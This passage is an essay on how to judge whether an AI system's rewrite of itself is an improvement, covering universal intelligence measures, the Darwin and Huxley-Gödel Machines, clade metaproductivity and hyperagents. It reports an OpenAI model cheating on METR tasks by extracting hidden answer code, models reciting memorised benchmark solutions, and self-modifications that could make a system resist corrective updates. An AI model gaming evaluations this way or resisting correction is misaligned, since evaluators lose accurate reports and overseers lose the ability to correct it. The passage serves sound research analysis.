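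Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the set of all computable environments, so no policy dominates any other. Suppose a candidate dominated the current version. The two must act differently after some history of observations, or they would earn the same rewards everywhere. Some computable environment reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the system does what the current version would do, and 0 forever if it does anything else. The candidate does worse in that environment, so it doesn't dominate the current version.

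Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments", and every policy has its own. They are quite simple, because each one needs to store only a single history and the right response to it. Excluding complicated environments would therefore not help much.

In the earlier table of programming systems, version B dominated P because there were only two criteria. With a criterion for every computable environment, no change in behaviour can pass the dominance test, not even replacing random button-pressing with AIXI. If two policies act differently in some environment, there is therefore also one set of weights that favours the first and another that favours the second. Putting enough weight on the right buddy environment produces either result.

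The no-free-lunch theorem applies to averages under equal weights, so unequal weights may still separate good changes from bad ones. The Pareto result shows that whether a change counts as good then depends entirely on the weights, since no change is good under every set of weights.

### The search for a natural reference machine

A defender of the measure can object that nobody would choose a reference machine designed to punish disobedience. If there were a natural reference machine, the trick cases wouldn't matter. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural and hope that the bad examples will help others define a natural one.

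One proposal is to require that the machine and a standard machine be able to imitate each other using short translators. This limits how far someone can skew the weights, but Leike and Hutter object that it only moves the choice to the standard machine. Their figures also suggest that the requirement might not exclude much. When ε is 0.001, their dogmatic machine needs only 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of the favoured policy, but that description is very short if the policy is "do nothing".

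Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard machine. He imagined a process that moves at random between universal machines and is more likely to move to those that the current one can imitate with a short translator. If the process settled into a stable pattern, the machines it visited most often could be considered the natural ones. Müller proved that no stable pattern exists. Leike and Hutter described his attempt as remarkable but unsuccessful, and in 2015 they did not expect an answer soon.

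A more practical response is to pick a reasonable machine and check whether the results look sensible. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, did this with BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. They generated BF programs at random and used each one as an environment. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so the sampling weights the environments without the need to compute K. They discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action.

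Legg and Veness tested six kinds of learning program, most of them on 10,000 sampled environments. When each trial lasted 100,000 turns, the scores were in the order they expected. A program that acted at random scored 0, standard learning algorithms came next, and MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI, scored highest. In shorter trials the order stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, which was slow to learn. Changing the number of symbols available to the environment, or the order in which the environment reported rewards and observations, made no important difference.

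The method could also be used to decide whether to accept a change. Legg and Veness recommend testing the current version and the candidate on the same sample of environments, so that neither gets an easier set.

These results are some evidence that the measure behaves sensibly on a plain machine. But Legg and Veness tried only small variations on one machine, and they expected larger differences to matter. A machine like the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that a programmer can describe compactly with lists, so the quickest way to raise a system's score would be to make it better at handling lists. A machine like Prolog would give more weight to environments with logical rules. Legg and Veness suggest that the best complex machine would closely resemble the real world, so that each challenge was weighted roughly by how often it really occurs. This is a sensible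 aim for someone building a useful system, but the measure would no longer depend only on mathematics.

Legg and Veness also expected AIXI to score well on any machine if it could practise on sample environments first. The dogmatic prior makes this doubtful. An AIXI that expects harm from leaving its policy will follow it during practice too, so it will never discover that leaving would have been harmless.

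### Changes that save time or memory

The Legg-Hutter score depends only on a system's policy, so a rewrite that leaves the policy unchanged leaves the score unchanged, however much time or memory it saves. If version B gives the same answers as P, it would not count as an improvement even if it cut the time per task from 100 seconds to a thousandth of a second. Speed makes no difference because, in the formal model, the system and the environment take turns, and the environment waits as long as necessary for the next action.

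Legg and Hutter deliberately left resource limits out of their definition of intelligence. Several of the definitions they surveyed mention limited time or computing power, additions they call "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computing are unavoidable, every real system is already subject to them, and the definition needn't mention them. If someone discovered a new kind of computer without those limits, it would be strange to deny that machines built with it were intelligent. People also don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. Legg and Hutter observe that a rat with human-level abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

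If a machine's score is high, Legg and Hutter do not care how it works, even if it finds every answer in an impossibly large look-up table. Leike and Hutter show that such a table would do very well, since a program can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing enough of AIXI's first moves and doing anything afterwards.

This defence is reasonable when the measure is used to define intelligence, but less convincing when it is used to decide which rewrites are improvements, since many rewrites only reduce computation. Legg and Hutter describe getting the most intelligence from each unit of computation as a key goal of AI research, but their formula doesn't measure this efficiency.

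A speedup can raise the score indirectly if the system uses the time it saves to act differently. Legg and Veness found that MC-AIXI scored higher when it ran more simulations before each move, and their test did not penalize the extra computation. Under a fixed time limit, a version that simulated twice as fast could run twice as many simulations and would probably score higher. Without a time limit, however, the old version could run the same simulations and get the same score.

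One way to bring time into the formula is to change how it measures complexity. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with Leonid Levin's measure or Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, both of which take account of a program's running time as well as its length. Either would make the weights computable. But the running time is the environment's, so the change would give less weight to environments that are slow to simulate without penalizing a system for being slow.

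Other definitions take into account the resources a system uses. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) defines general intelligence as the capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization". plex (2022), in an edit to the Alignment Forum's wiki, attributes that definition to Yudkowsky and relates it to Legg and Hutter's. Ben Goertzel proposed a formal version in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). His "pragmatic general intelligence" measures how well a system achieves goals in environments, given one probability distribution over goals and another over environments. "Efficient pragmatic general intelligence" adjusts that score for the computing resources the system uses.

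Goertzel wanted to describe people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised for particular goals and surroundings. His definitions work with any pair of distributions, so they don't require a single universal weighting. Two people who expect a system to face different goals can give it different scores and see exactly where they disagree.

A crude version of the efficient measure divides the percentage of tasks solved by the seconds per task. B then scores 1.2 and P scores 0.6, so this measure counts B as an improvement, which Legg and Hutter's formula does not. C scores 2.75 and A scores 0.39, so the measure also ranks the pairs that dominance could not. But simple division also gives high scores to systems that do almost nothing very quickly. A program that always gives the same answer, solves 1% of tasks and takes a hundredth of a second per task would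 score 100. A more careful formula could require a minimum level of success or give time less weight, but someone would have to choose the minimum or the weight. If the formula also includes memory, someone has to decide how many megabytes to treat as equal to one second.

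## Judging a change by results on chosen tasks

Most builders of self-modifying systems choose tasks, run the original and modified versions on them, and call the change an improvement if the modified version scores higher. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that nearly all study improvement against a fixed evaluator outside the system, such as a test suite. J is then the evaluator's score.

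This approach doesn't require a proof, which the Gödel machine needs but in practice would almost never find. For example, whether a new testing tool helps a program that writes code depends on the task and on how the program's language model was trained. Researchers have no axioms from which to prove that the tool helps, but they can run the program with and without it and count the solved tasks.

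The approach also makes the purpose explicit without requiring a general theory of it. Nobody has a formula for a good bug fix, but programmers can collect 500 real bugs and write tests that a fix should pass. Critics can read the list and object to the choice of bugs, which is much harder to do with the preferences implicit in a reference machine.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. The system improves a coding agent, a program that gives a language model tools for reading, writing and running code. The language model stays fixed, and the agent rewrites the Python code around it, including its prompts and tools. The first agent had only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

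Each round has five steps:

1. The system starts from an archive of every working agent made so far, with their scores. At first the archive holds one agent.
2. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
3. A separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and describes one general improvement. The parent then edits a copy of its own code to add it.
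4. The system tests the child on 10 tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents get a further 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

In step 2, an agent's chance of selection is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n}$$

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is its number of working children. A childless agent that solves 50% of tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.047, so the system picks the better one about ten times as often. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are almost level.

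Step 5 can accept a child that scores below its parent, and so is worse by the builders' own criterion. The score is used only to choose parents and to name the best agent at the end. Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed it this way because a change that lowers the score may make a better change possible later. In their main run, the best agent's lineage included two agents that scored below their parents.

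That run lasted 80 rounds and used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks taken from real problems in open-source Python projects. The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on the staged sample of up to 200 tasks. OpenHands, a leading open-source agent designed by people, scored 51.0% on the same 200. The successful changes were mostly practical, such as letting the agent view selected lines of a file, replace text without rewriting the whole file, and try again when its first attempt changed only test files.

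### Controls, transfer and cost

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system. The Polyglot column gives results on 50 programming exercises in several languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, unmodified | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
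| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The SWE-bench score rose by 30 points in the full run and by 19 points when the first agent made every edit. So 19 of the 30 points did not depend on the editor getting better at editing, and the other 11 are the evidence for recursive self-improvement. The full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the run with the fixed editor cost about $10,000. Equal spending might have narrowed the gap, but the fixed editor's gains tapered off early, so more money might not have helped it much.

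The 50 Polyglot exercises were also used in selecting the best agent. That agent scored 38.0% on them but 30.7% on the whole benchmark, while the first agent scored almost the same on both, so chance probably contributed to the higher figure.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether the gains were specific to one setting by moving the best agents to new ones. The best agent on SWE-bench had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. With o3-mini, an OpenAI model, it scored 33.0%, compared with 23.0% for the first agent. The same agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent that the system had developed on Polyglot.

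Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The best Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its language model, it scored 1.3 points higher on Polyglot than the first agent, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it scored 1.2 points higher. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also count these two Polyglot gains as evidence of generality, but each amounts to about three tasks.

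The better agents tended to cost more to run, and the score does not include this cost. A customer who pays for every call to the language model might prefer a cheaper agent from the middle of the archive.

### Later systems

Scores have risen since. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists results for three systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants do, scored 56.7% on a 60-task sample. Group-Evolving Agents scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, which ranks its versions by a weighted score, rose from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks. *Mendel Gödel Machine* reports 78.3% on 60 tasks. These systems used different language models and task samples, so the figures don't show which method of self-modification is best.

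Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, made a more controlled comparison. They used one group of tasks from each benchmark to guide the search and a separate group to calculate the final score. They gave every method the same number of test runs and repeated each experiment twelve times. One method copied the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents. The other, their own, uses the text of an edit to predict how well the edited agent will do.

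On 145 Polyglot tasks that had played no part in choosing the agents, the starting agent scored 57.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Huxley-Gödel method's agent 64.0% and the new method's 65.2%. With GPT-4o, the scores were 22.0%, 25.7% and 28.4%. These gains of four to eight points are modest compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain, perhaps partly because the starting agent already had some of the easy improvements, such as running tests and retrying after a failure. Still, gains on tasks not used for selection are good evidence that a search of this kind can produce real improvements.

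### How the scoring rule changes the verdict

To score a system on a list of tasks, someone must decide what counts as solving one. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

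METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic. A system deciding whether to replace Opus with Sol would find the two about equal under METR's usual rule, but would probably find Sol far better under a rule that allowed cheating.

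The usual rule is easy to defend, since few users want a program that cheats. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and relied instead on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond existing models.

### How the surrounding software changes the verdict

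ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, scored by how few actions a player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of results for the model, each using a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

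| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Whether a change counts as an improvement can depend on the harness. Moving from no reasoning to low reasoning halves the score on the Standard harness but raises it slightly on the Provider Adapter, so an agent that tested this change to its own settings would reject it under the first harness and accept it under the second.

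OpenAI had already argued that the generic harness understated its models' ability. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old history. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every action. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its customers use. This is sensible advice for a customer, but OpenAI also benefits from the higher score.

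ARC Prize keeps both results because the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures a model with the features its maker built for it. It is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage did this, setting Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter beside Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

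For a self-modifying agent, the harness may be part of the system. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only its harness. If an agent replaced its own Standard harness with the Provider Adapter, the extra 37 points would count as an improvement in the agent but not in its language model.

### Faulty tasks

The tasks themselves can be flawed. In SWE-bench Verified, a program reads a description of a problem, changes the code, and passes if hidden tests succeed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests accept only one way of writing the solution. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions.

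About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty, so a programmer who fixed every problem correctly but couldn't guess what the hidden tests required might score no more than about 84%.

A model can raise its score by remembering the answers. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions, presumably because they had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, django-14725, the model recalled a parameter from Django's release notes that the tests required but the task description didn't mention. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting them.

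The Darwin Gödel Machine's 200 tasks include django-14725 and three others that OpenAI found models reciting from memory. Memorization alone is unlikely to explain the machine's rise in score, because its first and last agents used the same language model. The effect of faulty tests is harder to rule out. They may have lowered the scores of agents that wrote correct code, and so steered the search away from those agents.

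OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken. An independent audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the best scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

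### Whether a task list is too narrow

Any finite list of tasks leaves out almost everything a system might do. The 200 SWE-bench tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine's sample come from only three Python projects, and about three-quarters come from Django, a toolkit for building websites. In terms of the universal measure, a task list gives every listed task equal weight and every other environment zero weight. A critic can fairly say that a higher score shows improvement only on the listed tasks.

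A defender of this standard can accept that it favours the chosen tasks and deny that this is a fault. A company that maintains Django websites wants a program that fixes Django bugs and does not need it to play chess well. By the no-free-lunch theorem, any standard that ranks one search method above another has to favour some problems, so publishing the list of tasks is more honest than claiming to have no preference.

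This reply works as long as the claim is no broader than the purpose and the score measures how well the system serves that purpose. Zhang, Hu and colleagues claim more than skill with three projects, so they need their transfer tests. Those results support a claim about programming tasks with automatic tests, but not about designing software or working out what a customer wants. When a model cheats or recites an answer, the reply fails because the score doesn't measure even the narrow skill.

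A list of tasks can also become too easy. Once a version scores 99.9%, no candidate can do measurably better, however much room for improvement remains outside the list. ARC Prize says that its games, unlike most real problems, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and it is already considering what to test next. Somebody has to make that decision, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their classification of self-improving systems records who checks an improvement against the current criterion, not whether that criterion is still the right one.

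The reply is weakest when the purpose is further self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at fixing other people's code is also better at rewriting its own. This is plausible because both tasks are programming, and because 51.3% of the new agents in the main run could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit. But the benchmark doesn't measure how good an agent's descendants are.

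## Judging a change by the capacity to improve further

A fourth view ranks a candidate by how good its descendants can become. The capacity to improve further separates recursive self-improvement from ordinary self-improvement, a distinction that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to Yudkowsky. If a system will rewrite itself hundreds of times, a change that makes every later rewrite better matters more than a few points on today's benchmark.

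Suppose a coding agent that solves 8 of 20 test tasks produces two candidates, X and Y. X adds advice about common bugs. Y adds a log of which edits to its own code helped and which backfired. The log doesn't help with the test tasks. Each candidate then produces a child, which produces a grandchild.

| Candidate | Own score | Child's score | Grandchild's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
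| Y | 8 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

A rule that accepts only higher scores would take X and reject Y. But X's descendants soon run out of useful advice to add, while Y's make better edits as the log fills up. If there is time for two more generations, Y is the better parent. The Darwin Gödel Machine would keep both in its archive, but it picks parents partly by their own scores, so at first it would be almost twice as likely to pick X as Y.

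### Ordering programs by their distance from a target

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* turns this idea into an exact ordering. It treats each program in a finite set as a list of probabilities, one for each program it might write next. One program is the target. At each step the current program writes another, and the system switches to the new one only if its score, the expected number of steps from it to the target, is lower.

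| Program | What it writes | Expected steps to program 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (target) | | 0 |
| 2 | program 1 (75%) or program 3 (25%) | 1.33 |
| 3 | any of the four, with equal probability | 2.67 |
| 4 | program 2 (58%) or itself (42%) | 3.06 |

The scores depend on which switches the system accepts, and those switches depend on the scores. The calculation resolves this apparent circularity in the definition by starting at the target and adding the nearest remaining program each time. The first is program 2, which needs 1.33 steps on average because the system ignores program 3 whenever program 2 writes it.

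A program can rank highly without ever writing the target itself. If program 4 had a 90% chance of writing program 2, it would need only about 2.4 steps and would rank above program 3, which sometimes writes the target.

The paper also reports simulations on random sets of up to 2²⁰ programs. The starting program picked its successor uniformly at random, so without switching it would have needed about a million steps on the largest set. With switching, the expected number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs. But computing the scores in advance took longer than checking every program for the target. The simulations therefore show how valuable the ordering by score would be to someone who already had it, but not how a real system could get it.

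### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, estimate a similar quantity from test results. They borrow the word "clade" from biology, where it means an ancestor together with all its descendants. The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent a is

$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(T,a)=E\left[\max_{a'\in C(T_B,a)}U(a')\right]$$

T is the family tree so far, and π is the search policy, the rule for choosing which agents to modify and test. T_B is the tree when the budget runs out, C(T_B, a) is the clade of a in that tree, and U is the share of benchmark tasks an agent solves. CMP is the expected score of the best agent in the clade at the end of the search. This form assumes the search can identify the best agent. The general definition uses whichever agent the search would select.

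Nobody can observe the final tree in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates CMP from the test results so far, dividing the number of tasks solved by all agents in the clade by the number attempted. In the family tree above, X's clade has solved 32 of 60 and Y's 30 of 60, so X's estimate is still higher. This estimate is an average, while CMP depends on the best descendant, so the search compensates by testing agents with good results more often. If Y's grandchild solved 26 of another 40 tasks, Y's estimate would rise to 56 of 100 and pass X's.

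To choose a parent, the search draws a random number for each agent and modifies the agent with the highest draw. An agent's draw tends to be higher if its clade has better results and varies more if its clade has had few tests, so an agent with a little-tested clade is still sometimes chosen.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues then measured how well an agent's own score predicts the best score among its descendants. In the trees grown by the Self-Improving Coding Agent, the correlation was 0.44 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.27 on Polyglot. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's trees, it was 0.29 and 0.38. They call this weak relation the "Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch". The clade estimate was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, even after they removed the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant.

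The size of the advantage depends on how the predictions are weighted. Those figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests. With equal weights, the clade estimate's correlation on SWE-bench falls to 0.51, against 0.44 and 0.41 for the other two methods. The clade estimate also uses results from existing descendants, and a new candidate has none. Darzi and colleagues show that before any tests the random draw averages one half, whatever the edit changed. A system can use the estimate to help choose among established families, but not to decide whether to accept a candidate it has just written.

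In the main comparison, all three methods started from the same agent and had a limit of 800 tests.

| Method | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

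The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is two tasks. Some of the time saved comes from running edits and tests in parallel, which doesn't depend on how the search values a clade. A longer run on all 500 tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that weren't among those 500, the resulting agent scored 40.1% and its ancestor scored 34.8%. So the search finds better agents, but these results don't isolate the clade estimate's contribution.

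Darzi and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of judging changes by the capacity to improve further. On Polyglot with Claude Sonnet 4.5, their version of the Huxley-Gödel method scored 3.6 points higher than a method that used only the parent's score. But the parent-score method used about two-thirds of its tests on trial edits before the search began, and their paper is inconsistent about whether the Huxley-Gödel draws used each agent's own results or those of its whole clade.

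### When clade metaproductivity matches the Gödel machine

Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- only the final agent's utility counts, and nothing earns reward along the way
- utility is performance on tasks that the system can repeat under the same conditions
- the machine knows the utility function, and its proofs cost nothing
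- the budget is finite and known, and each self-modification uses one unit of it

In this setting, the machine must choose between its current version and a candidate. The final agent will be the version it keeps or one of that version's descendants. CMP is the expected utility of that final agent, so the machine should keep the version with the higher CMP, or the current version if they tie.

Under these assumptions, judging a change by its descendants leads to the same choice as judging it by expected utility. The two can differ if the system earns rewards throughout its life. X might then be the right choice because it solves more tasks now, even though Y has better descendants. The assumptions also treat proofs as using no resources, whereas Schmidhuber's original design had to account for the resources they use. The theorem covers only the true CMP, so it doesn't guarantee that a search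 guided by the estimate will choose well.

### Why skill at a task and skill at self-improvement come apart

Zhang, Hu and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine on the assumption that skill at coding tasks carries over to self-improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption is unlikely to hold outside coding. An agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't necessarily get better at modifying its own code. To improve itself, it has to work out why it failed, think of a change and implement it, and writing poems gives it little practice at any of these.

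A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including the meta agent itself. On one task, predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, the median test score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.71. When the original meta agent made every edit, the median stayed at 0.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measure the meta agent separately with a metric they call "improvement@k". They fix one meta agent, let it produce up to k new task agents, and record how much the best of them improves on the starting score. They moved hyperagents that had developed on paper review and on designing rewards for simulated robots to the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

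| Part carried over to the new task | Median gain after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

The original program and the experienced hyperagents both started with a median score of 0 on the new task, so the benchmark would have ranked them equally. But the experienced meta agents had learned to track scores across generations and to keep notes on changes that backfired, much like Y's log. This is the clearest evidence for the fourth view, because it separates present performance from the capacity to improve.

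The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The original task agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the 0.63 comes from learning the format. In a longer experiment, the meta agents could also rewrite themselves. After 200 rounds, the experienced hyperagents reached 0.64 and the inexperienced ones 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience gave the hyperagents a head start, but it's unclear whether it raised the level they could eventually reach.

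### Changes that damage the ability to learn

A self-modification can raise a system's current utility while making it worse at learning from data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this the utility-learning tension.

In one example, a system learns to label numbers between −1 and 1 as positive or negative, using the sign of a polynomial. It may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this increases its utility. A higher degree never fits the existing data worse and often fits better, so each step can look like an improvement. But a polynomial of degree 19 can match any set of labels on 20 different numbers. If the labels were chosen by coin flips, the system would score 100% on the examples it had seen and about 50% on new ones.

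The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which a collection of rules can match every possible set of labels. For polynomials of degree d on a line, it is d + 1.

Let G be the collection of every rule the system could reach through a series of changes it would accept. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that the system keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if there is a finite number K such that

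$$VC(G)\le K.$$

The guarantee is that for any chosen accuracy and confidence level, some number of examples is enough for the system to do nearly as well as the best rule in G. The same number must work for every data source. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from an unchanging source.

A good fit is evidence of a real pattern only if the system could have failed to fit the data. If the rules in G can match only a limited number of arbitrary labels, a good fit to far more examples than that is informative. Without such a limit, the system could have fitted anything. The limit has to hold for every version the system might become, not just the current one. For example, polynomials of any fixed degree have a finite VC dimension, but a system that can keep raising the degree has no limit.

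The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary self-modifying systems will lose the ability to learn. To prove that some systems cross the boundary, Wang, Dorchen and Jin assume that the system can always add capacity and that its utility function rewards capacity for its own sake. The guarantee also covers the worst possible source of data, so a system without it may still learn well in practice. Large neural networks, for example, can fit random labels and still predict well on real data.

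Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose accepting a change only if it lowers the error on separate validation data by more than a set margin and keeps the new rules within a collection of limited capacity that the designer fixed in advance. With high probability, each accepted change lowers the true error by at least a chosen amount. If the true error starts at 30%, the best rule in the collection has an error of 10%, and each change must gain at least 2 points, the system can accept at most ten changes. The designer can raise the capacity limit as more data becomes available, but the system must not be allowed to weaken either condition itself.

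*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) raises the same problem for safety training. If a system's changes make it resistant to further updates, corrective feedback may stop working. Even if those changes raise its score today, they would then prevent improvements that its developers might want later.

### Choosing the tasks and the number of generations

The fourth view can't be the only standard. If each version were judged only by its descendants, and those only by their own, no version would ever get a score. A family of programs could also become steadily better at rewriting itself without doing anything else that anyone wanted. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores every descendant on benchmark tasks, which avoids both problems but makes it vulnerable to faulty and narrow benchmarks.

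Repeated selection can make those problems worse. If every generation is tested on the same 60 tasks, a family that adapts to the quirks of those tasks will look productive. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* cites evidence that automatically evolved harnesses can overfit severely and may do no better than simple methods that use more computation on each task.

A supporter of the fourth view could reply that the choice of tasks matters less when judging the capacity to improve than when judging present performance. A log of failed edits should be useful whether the aim is to fix bugs or grade proofs. The hyperagents' transfer to mathematics supports this, though it was tested on only one new task, which was scored automatically. The result suggests that some ways of improving are useful for many purposes, but a builder still has to choose a purpose before anyone can measure the gain.

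The verdict also depends on how many generations are counted and how heavily later gains are discounted. In the family tree above, X is ahead of Y and X's child is ahead of Y's child, but Y's grandchildren are ahead of X's. The Huxley-Gödel Machine counts whatever descendants the search can produce before its budget runs out, so a larger budget could reverse its ranking of X and Y. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues discount later gains when they choose which hyperagents to transfer, because a gain many generations later is weaker evidence about the original agent.

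Allowing unlimited time doesn't remove the choice. In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, all 100 simulated runs on one of the million-program sets reached the target, so only the number of steps, not final quality, could distinguish one starting program from another. But counting steps requires a target, and the ranking can depend on where the target is set. If the target is 55% of tasks solved, X's family reaches it in one generation and Y's in two. If the target is 60%, only Y's family reaches it within the two generations shown.

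*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines "recursive gain" as a successor's ability to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. To apply this definition, someone has to decide which improvements are comparable and how to add up different kinds of work.

An evaluator must also choose which descendants to count. CMP counts only the best one, which makes sense when a laboratory can easily discard the failures. A company that puts every new version into service would care more about the average or the worst. Even the Huxley-Gödel Machine stops counting descendants when its budget runs out, and then chooses which agent to return by each agent's own test results.

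## The view that improvement has no single scale

Each view so far produces a number that ranks one version against another. The fifth view is that no single number can measure improvement in general. A change can make a system better at some things and worse at others, and there may be no answer to whether it has improved overall.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defend this view for intelligence. They reject the "linear model", which places all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. They compare AI systems with people and animals and don't discuss programs that edit themselves. But comparing a candidate version with the current one also means ranking two systems, so the argument should apply there.

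### Why there may always be another plausible scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Legg and Hutter started from almost the same definition and turned it into a single score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that any such score depends on arbitrary choices, and they imagine someone trying to build one:

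1. Divide cognitive tasks into types.
2. Give each type a weight.
3. Measure how well the system does on each type.
4. Combine the results into one number, perhaps with a formula that gives a low total to any system that fails badly at something important.

Suppose this procedure, Model X, gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

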